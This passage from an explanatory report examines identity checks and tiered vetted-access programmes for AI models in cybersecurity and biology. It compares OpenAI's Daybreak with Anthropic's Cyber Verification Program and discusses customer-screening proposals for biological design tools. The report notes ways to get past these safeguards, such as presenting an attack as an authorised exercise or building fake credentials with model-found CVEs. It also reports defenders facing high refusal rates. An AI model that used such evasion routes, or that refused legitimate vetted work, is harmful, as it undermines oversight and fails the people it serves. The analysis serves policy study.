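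The genuine documents in that test came from two states, Maryland and California. An AI company that accepts passports and identity cards from most countries has to recognise far more designs. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that, in an earlier DHS round, accuracy varied with the state that issued the document and the phone that photographed it. DHS then recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted the figure. That is a lenient limit for a check that guards a dangerous capability, since a product could accept nearly one forgery in ten and still comply.

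Face matching was much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test with 1,632 volunteers and three ordinary phone models. Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons between different people. But only ten of the sixteen products met all of DHS's minimum standards, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* notes that three rejected more than half of the pairs that came from the same person.

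Most comparisons in such a test are between people who look nothing alike. When DHS compared demographically similar people, the median product's false match rate was about eleven times higher, and only seven of the sixteen products had acceptable rates. Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%, twice NIST's general limit. These figures are the better guide to deliberate impersonation, because an impostor is unlikely to use the document of someone of a different sex or a very different age.

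Results for liveness fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active products met at least the minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of twelve passive products did. Passive tests can be quicker (Paravision's took 2.3 seconds, while Idemia's active test took 23), so a company that wants fast sign-ups has a reason to prefer them even though they mostly did worse.

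### Differences between groups of users

Error rates can differ greatly between groups of users, even if the average is low. NIST allows a product's error rate for any group, such as older people or people with darker skin, to be at most 25% higher than its overall rate. For example, if the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's rate may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. The product must also use the same threshold for everyone.

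Some face software is far outside that margin. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested software for comparing faces as forensic evidence. On one set of real photographs, one system's false match rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median group's, while its rate for White faces was 0.3 times the median group's. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men, and the rate for people aged 50 and over was 2.6 times the average. Among seven openly available systems, the gap between ethnic groups was smaller, with the highest rate roughly three times the lowest on ordinary photographs. Products for remote identity checks may do better or worse than these systems.

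A high false match rate makes members of the affected group easier to impersonate. If an older woman's passport is stolen, the face match protects her less well than it would a young man. The high rate doesn't lead to more refusals, which come from false non-matches and other parts of the check. In the DHS tests, a couple of products had trouble finding the portrait on the document more often for some groups than for others. Paravision, which sells a passive system, says DHS also found that some active liveness systems made more errors with older users.

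NIST requires independent tests of face and liveness software across demographic groups, and providers must publish the results. It also lists people who may need a trusted referee to complete an identity check, including disabled and older people, victims of identity theft, and anyone who has lost documents in a disaster. An AI company outside the federal system has no duty to offer a referee.

### Forged images and video

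Generative AI can produce convincing images of documents and videos of faces, which weakens checks that rely on a camera. NIST warns that every type of remote identity proofing, including a live video call with a trained employee, is vulnerable to some degree. A face comparison offers no protection by itself, because the forged face may closely match the photo on the document. Live capture and liveness tests make the fraud harder, but NIST doesn't consider them sufficient.

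The DHS liveness results can't establish how serious the problem is, because they cover attacks staged in front of a camera, and forged media can also enter a system without passing through one. NIST requires providers to test for forged images and record how often their software misses them. Providers must publish their face-matching results, but they have to disclose these miss rates only to the services that rely on them, and only on request. Users and outside researchers therefore have little basis for comparing how well providers detect forged media, the threat that is changing fastest.

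Reading a passport's chip avoids part of the problem, because the provider checks a digital signature instead of judging a picture. The provider still has to connect the passport to the person holding it. If it does so with a remote selfie, forged video remains a threat.

A provider can also look for duplicate accounts by comparing each new selfie with those of everyone already enrolled. This could help it enforce a ban or stop one person from opening fifty accounts under different names. NIST allows at most one false alarm per thousand searches and requires a person to review each match before the provider refuses anyone, since the two users may be twins. However, these searches require the provider to keep a face record for every user, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

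### Identity checks on Claude

Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. A spokesperson said they applied to a small number of cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse. Anthropic's help page also mentions checks for access to certain capabilities and routine "platform integrity checks", but doesn't specify which capabilities or how often the routine checks happen. Users therefore can't predict from the published rules whether they will face a check. OpenAI began verifying the organisations behind API accounts in April 2025, as a condition for using some of its advanced models.

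To pass Anthropic's identity check, users must show the physical original of a government document that carries their photograph. Passports, driving licences and national identity cards all qualify. The company accepts documents from most countries but refuses photocopies, scans, temporary paper IDs, student cards and employee badges. It may also ask for a live selfie. It says the process usually takes less than five minutes, and that users who fail can try again, use another document or contact the company through a form.

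DHS's published results don't name the vendors, so they don't show how Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, compares with its competitors. Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie images. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention as well as to confirm a user's identity. Anthropic's help page refers to limits on how long Persona keeps the data but gives no number of days.

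Anthropic's revised privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, added a category called "Verification Data". According to ThePrint, it can include an image of the user's ID, the document number, the user's date of birth, a photograph or video of them, and a template of their face's geometry. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that such templates may count as biometric information under US state privacy laws. If a template leaks, the user can't change the shape of their face as they could change a password. The changes apply only to Anthropic's consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), not to its business plans or developer platform.

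Some users object to the vendor as well as to the check. In early 2026 the messaging service Discord abandoned a plan to check ages through Persona after protests about Peter Thiel, a Persona investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. Researchers also found some of Persona's code on servers authorised for US government use. Persona denied working with federal agencies and called some of the concerns conspiracies. The choice of vendor can therefore affect how many honest users accept a check, whether or not their suspicions are fair.

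A document also reveals its holder's nationality and date of birth. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* reported complaints from holders of Russian passports who had lost their accounts after verification. One claimed to be a paying subscriber living legally in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't bar Russian citizens. Its help page says that it may ban verified users for breaking its rules, being under 18 or opening an account from an unsupported location. The complaints still illustrate a risk for users, who can't see which facts from their documents influenced a company's decision.

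### Proving one fact without giving a name

A provider often needs only one fact about a user, such as age or country. An attribute proof lets the user show that fact without revealing the rest of their identity document.

A digital identity wallet can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. For example, an authority issues Karin Holt a digitally signed document, which she keeps in an app on her phone. When a service asks whether she is over 18, she unlocks the app and approves the request, and the app sends a signed confirmation. The service checks the signature, so it doesn't have to judge whether a photograph looks genuine. But a proof of age alone wouldn't meet any identity assurance level (IAL), because every level requires identifying details that the proof leaves out.

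A wallet could also have helped in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the company had no immediate way to verify users' identities. Customers with suitable wallets could have proved their citizenship without revealing anything else. But an issuer would have had to certify their citizenship, which an ordinary driving licence doesn't do, and Anthropic would have had to accept digital documents, which it currently refuses.

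Whether such a proof is anonymous depends on its design. If the app sends the same signature each time, two services that compare their records can tell they have the same user. Issuers can avoid this with single-use credentials, or with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Users may still reveal their name in other ways, such as through a payment card or the contents of a conversation.

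Proving an age or nationality does little against bulk accounts, because one adult could truthfully prove they are over 18 for a thousand accounts. A personhood credential addresses this because the issuer gives each person at most one, after checking that they are real and haven't already received one. The user can then prove to an AI provider that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. In a common design, the provider sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but differs from the one other services see. The provider can therefore limit each person to one account and stop a banned user from opening another, without knowing anyone's name.

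To open 24,000 accounts under such a rule, a company would need the credentials of 24,000 people. Some people would lend or sell theirs, so the price of an account would depend on what they charged rather than the price of a SIM card. The limit also weakens if several issuers each give the same person a credential, or if people can easily replace a lost one and return under a new pseudonym. Strict replacement rules would prevent people from returning this way, but would lock out honest people who lose their phones.

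This privacy reduces or removes the provider's ability to attribute an attack to a person. If Daniel Moss enrolled with a personhood credential and hacked a company, the provider could ban his pseudonym but couldn't give the police his name. He would know this in advance, so the check would deter him less than showing a passport. This matters little for ordinary chat, where a provider mainly wants to prevent mass sign-ups, but much more for a model that writes working exploits.

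An employer's credential could preserve some attribution. The hospitals might certify that a user belongs to their security staff and privately record which employee received the credential, so they could identify Karin Holt if the provider reported a problem. For people without such an employer, the issuer could keep a sealed record linking pseudonyms to names and open it only under a court order. Users would then depend on the issuer to secure that record and on the courts to refuse improper requests.

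## Vetted access to models for cybersecurity work

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic divided their programmes for vetted security professionals into tiers. Individuals must first prove their identity, and organisations must provide details about themselves. Both must then explain their work. The higher tiers require much more evidence about the work but hardly any more about identity.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

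OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its strongest model for security work. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and had added automatic monitors for suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also interrupt honest developers and security staff while it was adjusting the safeguards. Individuals could avoid some interruptions by verifying their identity, and teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), individuals verified their identity with a photograph of a government ID, which Persona processed.

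In April, OpenAI began expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added more tiers. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused security work less often and could analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI wanted to rely on "clear, objective criteria" and to automate approvals over time, because it did not think it should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure.

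The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Daybreak launched in May and added two access tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models at the time. In November OpenAI added a more specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

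### Who can get Blue and Red

Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red adds work that closely resembles an attack. It covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), red teaming (longer exercises in which testers imitate a real attacker) and exploit development.

Adults with a paid plan and a hardware security key can apply for Blue as individuals. OpenAI limits Red to businesses and other organisations, although it says it may make exceptions for some individuals. In August it had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. An organisation applies once, through an administrator, and governments have a separate route. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

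OpenAI's reviewers may ask about an organisation's security capabilities as well as its plans. They consider identity, risk, intended use and how far the applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor measures benefit, so it could favour someone who maintains widely used software over an equally honest person who protects one small shop. OpenAI doesn't list the documents that would satisfy its reviewers or explain how they weigh these factors. Applicants therefore can't judge their chances from the published rules, which fall short of the objective criteria OpenAI described in April.

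The tier a user needs also depends on the model. These were the rules at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
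| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

When OpenAI introduced Blue in August, the tier covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of its best general models. By the end of November, someone with an individual Blue account got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on any 6.1 or 6.2 model. The models' ages don't fully explain this, because GPT-6 Astra has the same generation number as GPT-6 Sol and is still mostly closed to Blue. Astra's restriction is probably due to its Critical rating for cybersecurity, but OpenAI gives no reasons on its help page for the limits on the 6.1 and 6.2 models.

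OpenAI can also move models down to the lower tier. Earlier in November, only Red customers got fewer refusals on Astra, and OpenAI was working on extending this to Blue. By the end of the month, it had done so for Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval. This exception can help an employee of a large security firm but not a researcher working alone. OpenAI has given no timetable for opening the remaining models to Blue.

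### How much each tier unlocks

OpenAI compared the tiers with an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits into one attack. The test measures how often a model responds, not whether the response works. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. Under Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95.0%.

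Blue made so little difference because it removed only the automatic filters around GPT-5.6 Sol and left in place the refusals the model had learned in training. For example, when asked for a Mac program that decrypts a browser's stored cookies without the user's permission, GPT-5.6 Sol declined with or without Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. The test focuses on the attack-like work that Blue is not meant for, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with malware analysis or other routine defence.

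The figures suggest that someone who lied to get access to Blue would get little help with an attack, but another result from OpenAI makes that less certain. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. So the model will write exploits under Blue in some settings, and a dishonest user might find a way to present an attack so that the model treats it as a controlled exercise.

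Much of Red's advantage is therefore that it refuses fewer requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber also has some extra skill, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. But it did worse on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. A team that mainly finds and repairs flaws might lose little by staying with Blue, at least with the GPT-5.6 models OpenAI compared.

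### Anthropic's three tiers

According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company first gave only a few organisations access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, under the name Project Glasswing. Other professionals could apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models and had only one level. One applicant published Anthropic's approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval allowed basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

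On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three and added the Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, assessing and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitation of known attackers, development of exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
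| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

The September approval had covered penetration testing and red teaming, which now require the middle tier. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application.

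All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, but differ in which cyber safeguards Anthropic relaxes. OpenAI's tiers differ more in which models they include. An individual with Defense Access can use Anthropic's newest Mythos model for permitted work, while an individual with Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards.

Grading by task gives defenders better tools sooner, but it relies more on the filters. They have to distinguish validating a vulnerability, which Defense Access permits, from developing an exploit, which it doesn't, even though the two can involve nearly the same code. Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. The filters could also mistakenly give a Defense user help that the company meant to keep for vetted testing teams. OpenAI's approach limits the damage from such mistakes by keeping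 standard safeguards on its newest models for most Blue users.

Whatever the tier, Anthropic prohibits certain activities, including:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

Even a team with permission to test a power grid is not allowed to use Claude to overload it. The last item can stop only people who reveal their plans, which a careful attacker won't do. Approval also doesn't change Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

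OpenAI's prohibition depends more on permission. It forbids dual-use work with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A test that was acceptable on Monday can therefore be forbidden on Tuesday if the system's owner agreed to only one day of testing.

### Proving that a team does this work

An applicant for Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their security work, have the required protections for sign-in and software keys, and accept the terms. Organisations must also provide a legal name, an address and a business registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence that depends on the kind of applicant. In the table, CVE refers to the public catalogue of known software flaws.

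| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and either professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report |
| Security or testing firm | Any one of these: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST |
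| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

In-house teams at critical infrastructure operators must also show that their employer appears in the register for its sector. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval.

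Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, such as a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These rules are sensible because an attacker can invent a profile more easily than they can add a name to an accreditation body's register.

Some of the listed items are weaker evidence. Testing firms redact reports to keep their clients' weaknesses private, but redaction can also hide the details a reviewer would need to confirm that the client exists. A CVE credit used to be evidence of considerable skill, but it will become weaker evidence as models do more of the searching. OpenAI reports finding more than 400 vulnerabilities in a single operating system's kernel with GPT-5.6-Cyber. An attacker could register a company, use a model to find a flaw in an obscure program,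 report it responsibly and collect the credit in the company's name. That would still take time and leave a trail, so the requirement does make access harder to get.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic expects most operators of these systems to need only Defense Access, and running one isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access. An applicant must show that it has authority to test these systems and describe what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government".

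The government may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out, such as whether the applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic doesn't name the agencies involved or say whether they can veto an application. A European grid operator that applied might have to let a foreign government learn which systems it tests and how. It could reasonably decide not to apply, even if it had nothing to hide.

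### The two programmes compared

The table summarises what each tier requires and what it opens.

| Tier | Identity proof | Evidence of legitimacy | Open to individuals | Capability unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Identity verification for individuals; organisations may have a review of the organisation instead | Description of the work, plus any trust information OpenAI requests | Yes, from age 18 | Fewer refusals on some general models |
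| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Review of the organisation | A separate approval, with no published list of documents | Not by application | Fewer refusals on all supported general models, and access to cyber models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Photo ID and possibly a selfie; organisations add registration details | Description of the work | Yes | Defensive work on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Same as for an organisation with Defense Access | Evidence of the team's profession and standing, and for in-house and government teams, confirmation that tests are authorised | No | Penetration testing and exploit development on the same models |
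| Anthropic Specialized Access | Same as for an organisation with Defense Access | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | No | Attack testing of critical infrastructure on the same models |

Earlier in November, OpenAI described Red as requiring "stronger verification", but it didn't define the phrase and has since removed it from the page. Anthropic's upper tiers clearly differ in the evidence they require about an applicant's work. Requiring this evidence suits the problem better than stricter identity checks would, because the would-be attacker Daniel Moss could pass repeated passport checks but would struggle to show a connection to an accredited firm.

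People who use the most permissive tools may go through fewer identity checks than an individual applying for the lowest level of access. A researcher who applies for Blue has to verify her own identity. For enterprises, OpenAI may review the organisation instead of verifying individuals. Anthropic verifies the person who submits the application, and the organisation can then add other members of the named testing team, up to the limit of 75 users. The organisation has to attest that it carries out background checks, but the instructions don't ask for the other testers' passports, so Anthropic depends on the employer to notice if one of them has a false identity.

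Neither programme verifies the authorisation for each attack. An in-house team confirms that someone approves its tests in advance, but it doesn't have to show Anthropic the approval when it names a target. Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms includes nothing about authorisation, although the permitted work has to be authorised. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, which should help if the model starts to act outside that scope, but not if the researcher describes somebody else's server as their own.

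At the lower tiers, applicants may offer little more than a self-description as evidence of legitimacy. Moss could apply for Defense Access with his real passport and a plausible paragraph about protecting small businesses, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. His claim would be no easier to verify than a student's typed statement that they are on the blue team, but Anthropic would know his name and would have accepted him only for defensive tasks. In *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, OpenAI acknowledges that identification and information about professional use won't prevent all misuse, and that the programme also relies on other safeguards.

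### A researcher and a small firm apply

An independent researcher who has found twenty flaws in open-source software, and has a CVE credit for each, can apply for Blue and for Defense Access, and her record may help her. But she can't apply as an individual for Red Team Access to develop exploits that prove a flaw is serious, even though one recent CVE credit could qualify a firm.

She could register a one-person company. Her existing credits wouldn't count, because Anthropic wants the evidence in the firm's own name, but one new credit to the company might be enough. She would also need a company domain, devices under the company's control and a background check, which she would have to arrange on herself. She would be doing the same work, and Anthropic would know little more about her intentions. The rule that only organisations may apply makes more sense for a firm with several employees,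 which has contracts and a reputation to lose and where colleagues might notice misuse.

Researchers who won't give up a pseudonym are worse off still, because both programmes require individuals to verify their legal identity even at the lowest tier.

A firm with three testers, two of them certified, might have tested local companies' websites for four years without gaining accreditation or CVE credit. It can still meet Anthropic's requirements for smaller firms with its registration, website, certificates and a client reference. If one of the certified testers had left before the firm applied, it would not qualify, however good the remaining two were.

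Approval wouldn't yet let the firm use Claude for its ordinary work, because Anthropic treats work for customers as external use. That requires a further approval, with a target turnaround of about a week. The firm could apply as a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only results the staff have reviewed. It could not yet get approval for a product that lets clients prompt the model themselves.

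OpenAI's rules leave the firm less certain. OpenAI permits tests on systems that a user has explicit authority to test, which seems to include a client's website. But it excludes third-party customers and "customer-facing workflows", and directs firms with such work to a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists partners including Accenture, IBM and the testing specialist NCC Group. OpenAI describes the expansion as a controlled rollout and is still gathering interest, so a three-person firm may have to wait while larger competitors already use the models for clients.

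Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic's separate requirements for smaller firms reduce that problem, and a rejected firm can at least learn from its published lists what to obtain before reapplying. Neither measure can help people whose obstacle is working alone.

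### When OpenAI's own verification failed

In August 2026, some individuals lost their access to Blue. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised, called the issue "our error" and asked the users to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. It hasn't said what went wrong or how many people were affected.

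Several users described losing access in what seems to be the same event in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One had used the programme for more than a month before losing access without an email or warning. Support staff confirmed the technical issue and told the user to reapply, but the new check found the account ineligible. Another user reported exchanging more than twenty messages with an automated support system before learning that nobody could change or explain the account's status. These reports come from the users themselves, and people who regained access easily had less reason to post.

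Withdrawing access was probably right if the fault had approved people who never passed the check, because the programme would otherwise have left unverified users with looser safeguards. The decision is harder to defend if the fault only damaged the records of people who had passed. The later rejections don't show which of these happened, because some of those users may never have qualified and others may have been honest people whom the second check wrongly rejected. Several commercial products wrongly rejected honest people in the US government's tests.

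OpenAI tells users that if an account remains ineligible, its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding those details makes it harder for an attacker to learn which part of a forged application failed, but it also leaves honest users unable to find out what to correct. NIST's guidelines, which don't bind OpenAI, would require human staff who could overrule an automated decision. A security researcher who has planned a month's work around Blue can therefore suddenly lose access to it through no fault of their own and be unable to appeal to anyone with the authority to restore it.

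## Establishing a legitimate purpose in biology

OpenAI and Anthropic let individual security professionals apply for their lowest cyber tiers, but OpenAI's main programmes for biologists accept only organisations. A passport can show who a scientist is, but her employer may know things it doesn't show: whether anyone supervises her laboratory, whether she has a licence for the pathogens she studies, and whether a safety committee has seen her plans.

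Access checks in biology also depend on employers because a provider often can't tell whether a model's output is dangerous. A user can run an exploit against a test server to see if it works, but someone has to make a designed protein in a laboratory to find out what it does. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that software can't yet predict a protein's effects reliably. The usual filter, a homology search, compares a new sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, so it misses a harmful design that resembles none of them. Feldman et al. conclude that the company hosting a model should also ask whether it trusts the user.

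That argument applies best to tools that produce sequences. When a chat model answers in words, experts can often judge the risk from the question. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 test questions and sorted them by risk. They want models to answer the 144 harmless questions for anyone and to refuse the 249 most dangerous, such as how to get past DNA order screening, even when a verified researcher asks. The other 149 cover dual-use subjects, such as general methods of virus engineering, and are the only ones for which a legitimacy check would change the answer.

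### How DNA companies check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order already check why customers want it, because an attacker could use the DNA to build a pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules and guidance from 2024. All four recommend identifying every customer. They also recommend checking a customer's legitimacy and intended use if the order includes a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone build a dangerous agent.

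Customers asked to describe their intended use often write only "research purposes". The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit, therefore designed an order form that also asks for a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. In an early draft, IBBIS expected every established institution to provide this signature, but it then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Customers can now provide other evidence, such as the institution's legal registration or its biosafety training. The lack of an institutional email address is not a reliable warning sign either, since researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts.

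Being well known doesn't exempt a customer from screening. In June 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ordered DNA for tests that detect mpox and related viruses. The order included sequence from variola, the smallpox virus, so the seller put NIST through extra screening. NIST then sent the same order to other companies and found that their procedures differed.

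### NTI's checks and case studies

Carter and Butchello adapted the DNA companies' practices to the four risk levels in NTI's framework. Level 1 tools need no check. Each row of the table adds to the one above, and the host can choose among several kinds of evidence.

| What the user wants | What the host checks |
|---|---|
| To download a level 2 tool, or use a hosted level 3 tool | A working email address or phone number, and a link to a relevant institution or group, shown by an institutional address, membership or a reasonable explanation |
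| To download a level 3 tool, or use a hosted level 4 tool | Identity, by a call or a government ID; a place in the scientific community, shown by publications, conferences or the employer's mission; and training on misuse, if available |
| To download a level 4 tool | The project itself, through grant documents, the institution's support or oversight, or a colleague who knows the plans |

A colleague's confirmation is probably the best evidence in the table, provided the host finds the colleague's contact details itself, because an applicant can copy a grant letter more easily than they can recruit a second scientist to lie. DNA companies still often ask for more, including a biosafety officer's signature, when the ordered DNA resembles a pathogen's. Carter and Butchello note that a design tool supplies no physical material, though they would want more oversight if the tool controlled laboratory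 robots.

Their interviewees warned that measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to assess what applicants provide. Human review would help applicants with unusual evidence, but it takes staff time that many university developers don't have.

Six case studies behind the framework show how much an organisation's resources matter. One small international organisation had built a tool that disguises dangerous sequences, to test whether DNA screening would catch them. It planned to check each applicant's identity, affiliation and reason for wanting access. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly to pay lawyers. Two US national laboratories, by contrast, already had the computers, staff and legal support they needed.

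Some of the organisations avoided the problem of checking strangers. A small foundation shared its data mostly with people it already knew and felt no need for formal checks. One national laboratory lets outsiders use systems that combine AI with experiments, but only on its premises and under direct supervision. Another doesn't give outsiders its detailed model of US epidemics. Federal agencies ask for a scenario, and the laboratory's staff run it and brief them on the results. This gives the laboratory very tight control, but the model needs heavy computing, which limits how often it can be run, and few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists can't examine.

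Most of the organisations judged the risk of their tools case by case, with little guidance. Several described negotiating with journals, which usually require authors to share data and software. The cases come from interviews, and some of the organisations were still planning their systems, so the cases show the practical difficulties but not how often an impostor would get through.

### Know Your Scientist

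The proposal by Feldman and colleagues, published in February 2026, borrows from banks' customer checks. Its three "tiers" are layers of protection that apply together to every user, not levels that a user moves up through.

In the first layer, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, her role and the purpose of the work. The host keeps a list of trusted institutions and gives her access if hers is on it. It turns away anyone on a government exclusion list, such as a sanctions list. Institutions have to meet higher standards for riskier models. They might have to meet few requirements for a small protein model, while a model that designs whole genomes might be open only to institutions with proven oversight.

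The second layer screens what the model produces. If an influenza vaccine researcher generates something that resembles a viral protein, the system flags it, and a reviewer sees that it fits her project and lets her continue. The same output from someone who said he was studying mitochondria would lead to a closer review. Screening only has to flag outputs for a person to review, so it can be useful even though it is unreliable. It still misses a harmful design that doesn't resemble anything known.

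The third layer monitors each user over time. Several weak signals, such as repeated flagged outputs or work that drifts from the stated purpose, can together trigger a review. A person, not software, decides whether to suspend access.

### Whether institutions can carry the burden

Feldman and colleagues expect little extra work for researchers, because institutions already vet their staff and review experiments. A researcher would make one request and then mostly work without interruption. Hosts could start at once without new laws.

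This is plausible for a large university with a biosafety office. But IBBIS found that some good laboratories have no formal approval process. DNA companies also often struggle to reach the right biosafety official. An existing approval isn't enough to decide who should use a model, because even a detailed one doesn't list everyone who might contribute to a project or every sequence they might need. Institutions would have to create new records and keep them current.

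At first, the proposal would also give institutions less help than its main precedent, the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under that program, institutions control who enters the laboratory, but the Justice Department assesses the risk each person poses. A university vouching for a model user would have to rely on its own inquiries and published exclusion lists. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could later vet individual users of the riskiest models, though they consider this the hardest option to put into practice.

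Hosts could cut off a whole institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a model, and could share their exclusion lists so that it couldn't switch to another host. That would give institutions a good reason to vet carefully, but also a reason to reject anyone unusual, as banks did when they stopped serving whole groups of customers. It might also discourage institutions from reporting suspicious incidents. The proposal leaves appeals to each host.

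An institution could sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or independent researcher, by submitting the request for access, vetting the person, and overseeing their use. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, but it is a weak one. A department may refuse because it has no time, or because it would take on responsibility for a stranger and gain nothing.

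### OpenAI's two routes for biologists

OpenAI also relies on institutions to control their own users. It offers vetted organisations access to its general models for biology and, separately, to a specialised family called GPT-Rosalind.

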